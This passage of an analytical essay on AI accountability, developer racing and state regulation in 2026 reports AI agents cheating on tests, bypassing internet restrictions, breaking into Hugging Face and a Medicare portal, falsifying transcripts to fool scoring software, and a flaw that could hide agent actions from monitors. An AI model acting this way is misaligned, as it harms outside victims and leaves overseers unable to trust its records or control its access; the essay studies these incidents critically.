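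An attack on an outside system was a foreseeable kind of accident, at least for a company that had put together what its different teams knew. By July, OpenAI had evidence that its agents cheated on tests and got around restrictions on internet access. It had told them to practise hacking and had given some of them tasks they might never finish. No one could reasonably have predicted the exact sequence of events in the break-ins, and even one of the investigators later wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But courts hold a driver who texts at the wheel responsible for hitting a cyclist, even though he could not have predicted which cyclist he would hit.

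The Medicare case is harder. The agent's task was ordinary research, so an employee who set it would have had little reason to expect a break-in. But about three weeks earlier, a team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. That was a reason to watch other agents more closely, although it did not suggest that a government website in particular was at risk.

OpenAI had the power to stop the agents in both cases because it ran the models. In July it used that power, but only eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. In June it learned of the break-in only after the test was over, too late to stop it. The power to switch a system off is of little use if the operator finds out what the system is doing only after the harm is done.

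Alarms also need reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, replacing the command the agent had run with a different one. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring software, not people. But a human supervisor reading those transcripts would have been misled too.

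### Was it bad management?

A defender of the tool view can reply that both incidents were failures of configuration and management, because the agents had too much access and too little supervision, and the company was slow to act on what it learned. Several commentators made similar arguments about the Hugging Face breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on gaps in monitoring and governance. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted by Scimex (2026), said the real story behind the "rogue AI" headlines was "economics, geopolitics and governance".

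OpenAI's own tests support much of this reply. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If these findings are right, ordinary precautions OpenAI already used elsewhere could have prevented most of the harm.

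These figures probably overstate how effective the precautions are a little, because OpenAI produced them after the incident and had used what it learned to improve its monitoring. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. They would probably have achieved much less, because the 700 relied on each other's discoveries, but one successful break-in is enough to harm the victim.

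The reply does less to explain why the agents behaved as they did. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. During a training run that contributed to the main model, the agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI is responsible for the result because it set the rewards, but it did not choose the behaviour, and no manager could have found it by reading a list of settings. The tool view therefore needs to cover how companies train models as well as how they configure them.

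Both incidents also happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents, a stage that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as fairly safe. Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face's servers or Australia's health statistics; they took it without permission. Permissions limit what a system can do only if it can't bypass the software that enforces them, which is less certain when the system is good at finding flaws in software.

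Slow adoption would not have helped the victims either. A hospital can protect itself from a bad diagnostic system by waiting five years to buy one, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had not adopted OpenAI's agent and still had to deal with the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for harm to an organisation's own customers and staff than for harm to strangers.

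The incidents weaken Bryson's argument less, because it is about responsibility and does not depend on machines being predictable. Employers are often liable for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees make their own decisions and sometimes ignore instructions. Similarly, a company can be liable for what its AI agent does even if nobody there asked for it. OpenAI described the agents' conduct in July as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate if "directed" means "instructed", but it does not excuse the company that built the agents, ran them and left the monitors off.

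Whether the company has to answer depends on the law, and Australian law had gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell anyone about such a breach, as The Standard reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November 2026 the government promised to make reporting compulsory and to create a regulator that could impose penalties.

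It also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes one option, a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in, but they would still have to argue about which steps were reasonable. OpenAI's late-May warning would be relevant evidence.

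An offence like this works best when the developer runs the model itself, keeps records and is easy to find. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Services Australia learned whose agent had been in its portal because OpenAI told it, and a criminal running a copied model would be unlikely to report the access.

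## How competition between developers limits their choices

Suppose five developers start with equal numbers of customers. Four test each new model for six months before releasing it, and the fifth tests for three. Customers like getting new models early, so with each release the ratio of the fifth developer's customers to each rival's rises by 30%. After ten releases, the average testing time across all customers has fallen from 5.4 months to 3.7, although no developer has changed its policy and four of the five still think six months is right.

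Real managers would cut their own testing when they saw customers leaving, without waiting for ten releases, and a manager who expected to lose customers would cut it in advance. Caution would then fall faster than it would through selection alone, while market shares hardly changed. All five managers might prefer that everyone test for six months, but none of them can bring this about alone.

A developer can be responsible for a decision even if it had few good options. How many good options it has depends on what it would gain and risk by cutting corners.

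### A model of the race

There was little data on real AI races, so Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used game theory in *To regulate or not* to work out when competition makes developers reckless. In their model, two developers race through *W* rounds of work towards a dominant AI system. In each round they share market income *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize *B*, which the two split if they tie.

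A safe developer pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. A fast one skips the precautions, pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, so it needs only *W/s* rounds. But with probability *p*, it loses everything it has earned in a disaster. It also risks being caught cutting corners each round, in which case it earns nothing from the market that round.

The model has 100 virtual developers that race in pairs. Each can be always safe, always fast, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate those that earn more, so selection among them works through imitation.

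In one of the paper's cases, the race has 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, market income is 4 per round and safety costs 1. A fast developer moves 1.5 times as fast, faces a 60% risk of disaster, and has a 50% chance of being caught in any round. Average earnings per round then work out as follows:

- If both are safe, each gets half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for safety. That makes 51.
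- If both are fast, they finish sooner, so half the prize is worth 75 a round. The market adds 1.5. Each has a 40% chance of keeping this, which makes 30.6.
- If only one is fast, it wins the whole prize, worth 150 a round, plus 1.2 from the market. After the risk of disaster, that makes 60.5. The safe developer gets 1.8.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
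| Developer is fast | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Each developer earns more by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and earn 30.6, though they would have earned 51 if both had stayed safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both make this choice knowing that the risk is 60%. The conditional strategy doesn't help, because a developer that stays safe for even one round against a fast rival falls behind and loses the prize.

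When the prize is much larger than market income, there are two thresholds for *p*. Two safe developers each get *B*/2*W* per round, and two fast ones each get (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, so developers as a group do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Now suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or a fast rival. A safe developer gets *B*/2*W* against a safe rival and almost nothing against a fast one. Before allowing for disaster, a fast developer gets *sB/W* against a safe rival and *sB*/2*W* against a fast one, for a total 3*s* times as large. The safe strategy therefore spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

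| Risk of disaster | What spreads | What earns developers more as a group | Effect of a rule requiring caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Caution | Caution | None |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Speed | Caution | Helps them |
| Below 0.33 | Speed | Speed | Costs them money |

The problem in the middle zone depends on the level of risk. At a risk of 0.7, a developer that goes fast against a safe rival would earn 45.4, less than the 51 it could earn by being safe too. It would stay safe if it were sure its rival would, so reliable inspection could be enough. When the risk is below about 0.66, a developer earns more by going fast even if its rival is certain to be safe, and only a penalty or a reward can change that.

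The penalty also has to reduce what a developer gains by winning the race. Even if inspectors caught the fast developer in every round, its earnings against a safe rival would fall only from 60.5 to 60, because it would lose its market income but still win the prize. A penalty worth 30 a round would make safety the better choice against either kind of rival. A regulator that could block the release of the winning system would have a similar effect.

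More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win.

The length of the race matters even more. If the example had a million rounds instead of 100, the prize would add almost nothing to each round. A safe developer would then earn 1.0 per round against a safe rival and 1.8 against a fast one, while a fast developer would earn 0.5 against a safe rival and 0.6 against a fast one. The safe developer would earn more in both cases, even with the same speed and risk of disaster as before.

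A company that expects to sell AI for decades has much more reason to be careful than one that expects an early winner to take nearly everything. Nobody knows which kind of race this is, but executives' beliefs about it may be enough to change their behavior. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. A rival who agrees with him has reason both to be more careful and to hurry.

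The model is less convincing about when rules do harm. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. In the main version, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, and in an extension it also hurts the other developers. Neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race, so the calculation would leave out Hugging Face and Services Australia.

The paper also counts earnings per round. At a 30% risk of disaster, two fast developers each earn 53.6 a round and two safe ones each earn 51, so speed appears better. But the fast race lasts only 67 rounds, and over the whole race each fast developer earns about 3,570 on average, while each safe one earns 5,100. Speed is better only if finishing early has some further benefit, such as letting developers start another equally valuable race immediately. The same doubts apply to the paper's advice to encourage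 risk-taking in some long races. Its argument that competition can override a shared preference for caution doesn't depend on either assumption.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. More teams can increase the danger, and so can more enmity, which is roughly how much each team minds a rival winning. Both effects are strongest when risk-taking matters more than skill.

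The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. For example, a team that discovers it is two weeks behind knows that skipping two weeks of tests would let it catch up. A team that doesn't know where its rival stands might skip the tests and still lose, or skip them when it would have won anyway.

Inspection can reassure developers, but it may also add to the competitive pressure on them, depending on what it reveals. Learning that a rival is being careful makes it safer for a developer to be careful too, whereas learning that the rival is slightly ahead may make caution riskier. An inspector's report can reveal both. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public has good reasons to want that figure, but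 OpenAI can also use it to judge how fast it must improve its own models to keep up.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, came close to promising unconditional caution. It required the company to pause training more powerful models if their development outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

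Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is almost exactly the reasoning of the safe developer in the table, which earns 1.8 while its rival wins the prize.

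Competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise about the future more than what it was doing at the time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company lowered none of its existing precautions and promised to match a competitor's if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic also began publishing overall risk assessments. But it turned some of its most demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they make sense only if other developers adopt them too.

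OpenAI had allowed for a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included first confirming that the risks had really changed and publicly disclosing the adjustment. In August 2026 the company said it planned to update the framework, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*.

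Both policies resemble the conditional strategy in the model. A company that follows this strategy gives up little when everyone is careful and is protected when someone isn't. The threat of retaliation also discourages rivals from cutting corners in a long race, but not in a short one, where the fast developer wins anyway. How much a conditional promise benefits the public therefore depends on the least careful competitor. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes this complaint about Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

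### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the two leading frontier developers stopped training several times while rivals were close behind. The race model alone does not explain this, because under that model a developer with close rivals would keep training.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities |
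| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer. At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

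How much a developer risks by pausing depends on how close its rivals are. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the leader is three months ahead and its rival keeps going, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the lead and a six-week delay uses up nearly half. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

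These figures overstate the damage if the developer keeps working on other things, as both companies did. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August while it moved work to more secure systems. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

The companies say the pauses were expensive. OpenAI's stricter security caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither company has published an estimate of lost sales or customers, and it would be hard to make one. But Anthropic's delay gave OpenAI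 a chance to gain ground, because OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models on 1 October.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay and eleven days after the company joined the stock market. We can't tell how much of the rise had to do with safety. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, an index provider, was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors also knew something about the delay beforehand, because Anthropic had said in its prospectus in October that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month.

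### Were the pauses choices?

OpenAI's two training pauses are weaker evidence against the race model than they look, because both followed incidents. In the model, a developer becomes careful when it thinks the risk of disaster is high enough, and an accident is a good reason to raise its estimate of that risk. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits, new laws and the chance of a worse accident.

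It is similarly unclear why OpenAI shelved the release. Business customers don't want an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, so the company may have been protecting its product as much as the public.

Still, the pauses show that competition does not make it impossible for a developer to stop. OpenAI could stop within days when it had a reason to. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October.

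OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume training. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not checked the repairs. A company can agree to a pause more easily if it also chooses when the pause ends, and competitive pressure gives it a reason to end the pause early.

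Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of real freedom, because the company said no incident had prompted it. The delay is hard to verify because, as the blog Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Even that very sceptical blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic said in the prospectus that the delay was to protect the model's parameters from theft. A developer also has a commercial reason to prevent such theft, because a thief could hand its lead to a rival. Anthropic said it was also using the time to work on alignment and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

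Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 attracted little attention at the time, but it may have been the case in which a developer gave up the most. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He has an obvious interest in describing the decision as a sacrifice. If he is right, though, the case also shows how competition limits choice, because Anthropic could give up part of its lead only because it had one. A developer in third place would have found the same delay much harder to justify to its investors.

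In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it postponed a training run nine months later anyway. The wording of a pledge is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will stop. But the public needs a company to stop when the danger is high, and a company that pauses at its own discretion can instead choose a time when stopping does little harm to its business.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

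If competition keeps a developer from being more careful on its own, the obvious solution is for its rivals to slow down too. A public letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei made its title the goal of a detailed plan. He was worried about faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

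Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask for a halt. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of AI agents from such weak models. He said the models were now "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about timing is reasonable, although his company had spent the previous three years making the models more dangerous.

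Amodei's plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is hard because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, even for a good reason. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

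Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. We would expect three rivals to endorse a plan to slow down if they were in the middle zone of the race model, where everyone prefers general caution to general speed. But agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to slowing down, and a company that intended to keep racing would have had the same reason to praise it.

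Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement. But Meta was not in the lead, so its example doesn't show that a company would do the same if it risked losing the lead. His disagreement also matters more than one vote in five, because in a race with a large enough prize, a single developer that keeps going can put the others at a disadvantage if they slow down.

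Amodei has another answer to this problem, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) explains how it works in recruitment. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This makes caution a competitive advantage, which changes the selection pressure without requiring a law.

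The advantage has to be large enough, though. In the worked example above, a reputation for safety would need to be worth about 9.5 a round, or 19% of a safe developer's earnings, to keep a developer safe against a safe rival, and nearly 29 against a fast one. Better recruits might be worth 9.5 a round but are unlikely to be worth 29.

Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals end up copying both its safety practices and its rush towards more powerful AI. He thinks the practices are still "woefully inadequate" and don't make up for the added speed. Whether he is right depends partly on how fast the rivals would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

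The November essay also sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. Under the proposed limit on self-improvement, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to build more capable ones.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the short length to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. This pressure probably explains much of it, but a company might also reasonably start a new kind of rule with a short trial, and Amodei has said the period may get longer. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work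 qualifies.

Even so, the two numbers roughly show how much competition restricts a developer that says it wants to slow down. Acting alone, it was willing to wait less than a quarter of the shortest period its chief executive recommends for everyone.

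## Whether governments can act against the competition they are part of

If a company acting alone will wait only 14 days, a government could make it and all its rivals wait for 60. But governments have rivals too, and this competition can affect how they regulate, whereas the draughts that cool Ashby's water bath don't affect its thermostat. A government that regulates AI also taxes AI companies, buys their products and equips its army with them, so a rule that slows its developers may weaken the government itself.

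### States that turn a technology down

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. It holds that a state can refuse any technology, but if the technology brings economic or military power, the state will fall behind those that adopt it. Eventually it adopts the technology too, or stronger states coerce or conquer it. Either way the technology spreads, and each state has less choice when the rivalry is more intense.

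Japan's rulers shut out most foreigners in the 1630s, and during two centuries of peace the country largely neglected firearms. No rival was in a position to exploit that neglect until 1853, when American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived to demand trade. Twenty years later a new Japanese government was conscripting an army and equipping it with modern rifles.

Dafoe thinks the extent to which technology dictates what societies do depends on several conditions, above all the scale of analysis. Almost no state in the world could do without firearms over several centuries, but people in one country can still decide over ten years who may own a gun and what for. Pinch and Bijker studied the bicycle at roughly this smaller scale, which helps explain why they found so much choice.

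There is some evidence that competition between states pushes governments to adopt new technologies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more competing states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. But a country that adopts a technology early can still regulate it, for example by requiring cars to have brakes.

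Much depends on a rule's economic cost. Suppose two countries would both grow by 3% a year, and one adopts a rule that slows its growth to 2.9%. After 20 years its economy is about 2% smaller than its rival's, a gap unlikely to matter much militarily. If the rule slows growth to 1%, its economy ends up about a third smaller. Dafoe's theory therefore gives us good reason to doubt that a state can sustain very costly rules while its rivals do without them, but little reason to doubt that it can sustain rules that cost little.

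### When a state no longer needs its citizens

A government might also lose its reasons to protect people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human work.
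3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. People may end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to keep themselves alive.

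A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. It also needs people to staff its courts and offices, and police ordered to fire on a crowd might refuse. AI could weaken all of these constraints. In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions provide roughly half of government revenue. If revenue from AI companies' profits replaced most of that, the government could collect as much as before from far fewer taxpayers.

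Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resources such as oil and so have less need to respond to their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue if they are established first.

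The argument is compatible with Dafoe's. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks democracy spread because countries competed, and those that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If machines can do the work and the fighting, the same competition might favour governments that spend less on their people.

One criticism, made in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power while their AI systems still did what they wanted. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. *Also very rough response*, a LessWrong forum comment, replies that the convincing versions of the disempowerment argument don't need disobedient AI and don't end with a small group in charge. It also expresses doubt that people could protect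 themselves by owning index funds, which hold shares across the whole market, or by having the state tax AI. A state that taxed AI to support its citizens would resemble a rentier state even more closely.

The immediate problem for ordinary people is that they would depend on a regulator that no longer needed them. This is true whichever side is right, though the two sides would recommend different precautions.

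*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI keeps advancing uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. The objection is a good one for the early stages, when millions of people could be losing their jobs but could still vote, and might well vote to slow AI down. Another LessWrong commenter, responding to *Gradual disempowerment*, wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

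Pensioners are also a problem for the theory. Most of them no longer work, and they cost governments a great deal, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while soldiers and officials, who are people, respect elections. That is plausible, but it would mean that the worst danger comes only after AI has replaced much of the state as well as much of the workforce. No government has reached that point, so the events of 2026 can't test the theory directly, though they are a better test of Dafoe's.

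### Why the EU postponed its rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to begin. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and border control, or as safety components in products.

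| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
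| Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | December 2026 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new law's recitals attribute the delay in the EU's high-risk AI rules to late technical standards, which tell companies how to meet broadly worded duties, and to delays in setting up national authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, denied that the EU was "backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The official explanation has support outside the Commission. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet.

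Late standards explain only part of the package. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package also reduced paperwork and potential fines for companies with fewer than 750 employees. That relief didn't depend on when the standards arrived. A minister from Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

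That looks like Dafoe's mechanism, but the competition was not mainly over AI. The Commission had put forward ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release. A general worry about Europe's economy explains this better than a race to build the most capable models. If that race had been the main concern, we would expect the EU to have relaxed its duties on general-purpose models first, but it did not change their timetable. This may be partly because most frontier developers are American, so those duties burden European companies less.

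Campaigners blame lobbying for the delay to the EU's AI Act. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures show unequal access, but showing that it caused the delay would require comparable figures from the years when the EU was tightening its rules. Lobbying is also hard to separate from competition, because companies often lobby by warning that a rule will help their foreign rivals.

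Late standards probably made some delay unavoidable, and concern about competitiveness probably turned a technical fix into broader relief. The effect of lobbying is uncertain. The relief was limited. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave the EU more time.

But the delay may have a lasting effect, because the duties mostly don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could avoid the duties indefinitely, while a rival that launches the same system in January 2028 would have to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early. The law itself also gives companies a reason to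 leave old systems unimproved.

### Washington, the American states and China

The United States offers stronger evidence for Dafoe's view. On 26 September 2026, Donald Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

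The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". It has two of Scott's three parts of a control system, goals and monitoring, but no sanction. An auditor could find a serious problem, and the company could carry on with some damage to its reputation.

Washington can impose costs on its AI industry. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which costs American chipmakers business. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI stands for superintelligence, Trump's name for AI) reports that it allows some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, under licence. So the government's support for a rule depends on whether it thinks the rule will strengthen or weaken its position against China. Dafoe's theory predicts this, although Trump's general dislike of regulation would explain its objections to other rules equally well.

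American states have gone further. Illinois adopted an audit law for AI in July 2026, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic backed AI bills in California. Their support suggests that competition does not make companies oppose every rule. Under the race model, a developer in the middle zone would welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, but a company may instead back a mild bill to avoid a stricter one.

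These states do not compete militarily, because the federal government handles defence. They do compete for investment, but a law that covers everyone who sells to a state's residents still applies to a company that moves its head office to Texas. Their laws therefore show that governments can regulate despite economic competition, but are weak evidence about whether governments can do so under military competition.

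China is in the same military and economic race as the United States, and it has regulated anyway. Its rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before that, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, would disable their custom humanlike agents. The companies gave up a product because of a rule, which is clear evidence of corrective control. But disabling virtual companions does not weaken China's military, so the rule did not require the kind of sacrifice that matters to Dafoe. The EU's AI Act also avoids the rules that would require the most sacrifice, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

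### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement that binds both rivals at once could let each accept a rule that would put it at a disadvantage if it acted alone. On 25 September 2026, the day before Trump's remark about brakes, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which schedule the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

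Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun. He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's state news agency quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

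But VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. It is also unclear whether the meeting counted as the exchange promised for November.

An incident channel fits Dafoe's theory because neither side loses power by having one and both would benefit from avoiding an accidental war. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is a harder test of the theory. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. If a human check takes two minutes and an opponent's system responds in ten seconds, commanders will want to skip the check. Each side would also need to know that the other was keeping its promise, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just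 clicked "approve".

The agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments can restrain military AI, but it shows that rivalry hasn't stopped them from trying. Trump did not want to go much further. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said "we have to be careful" with the technology.

### When strict rules spread

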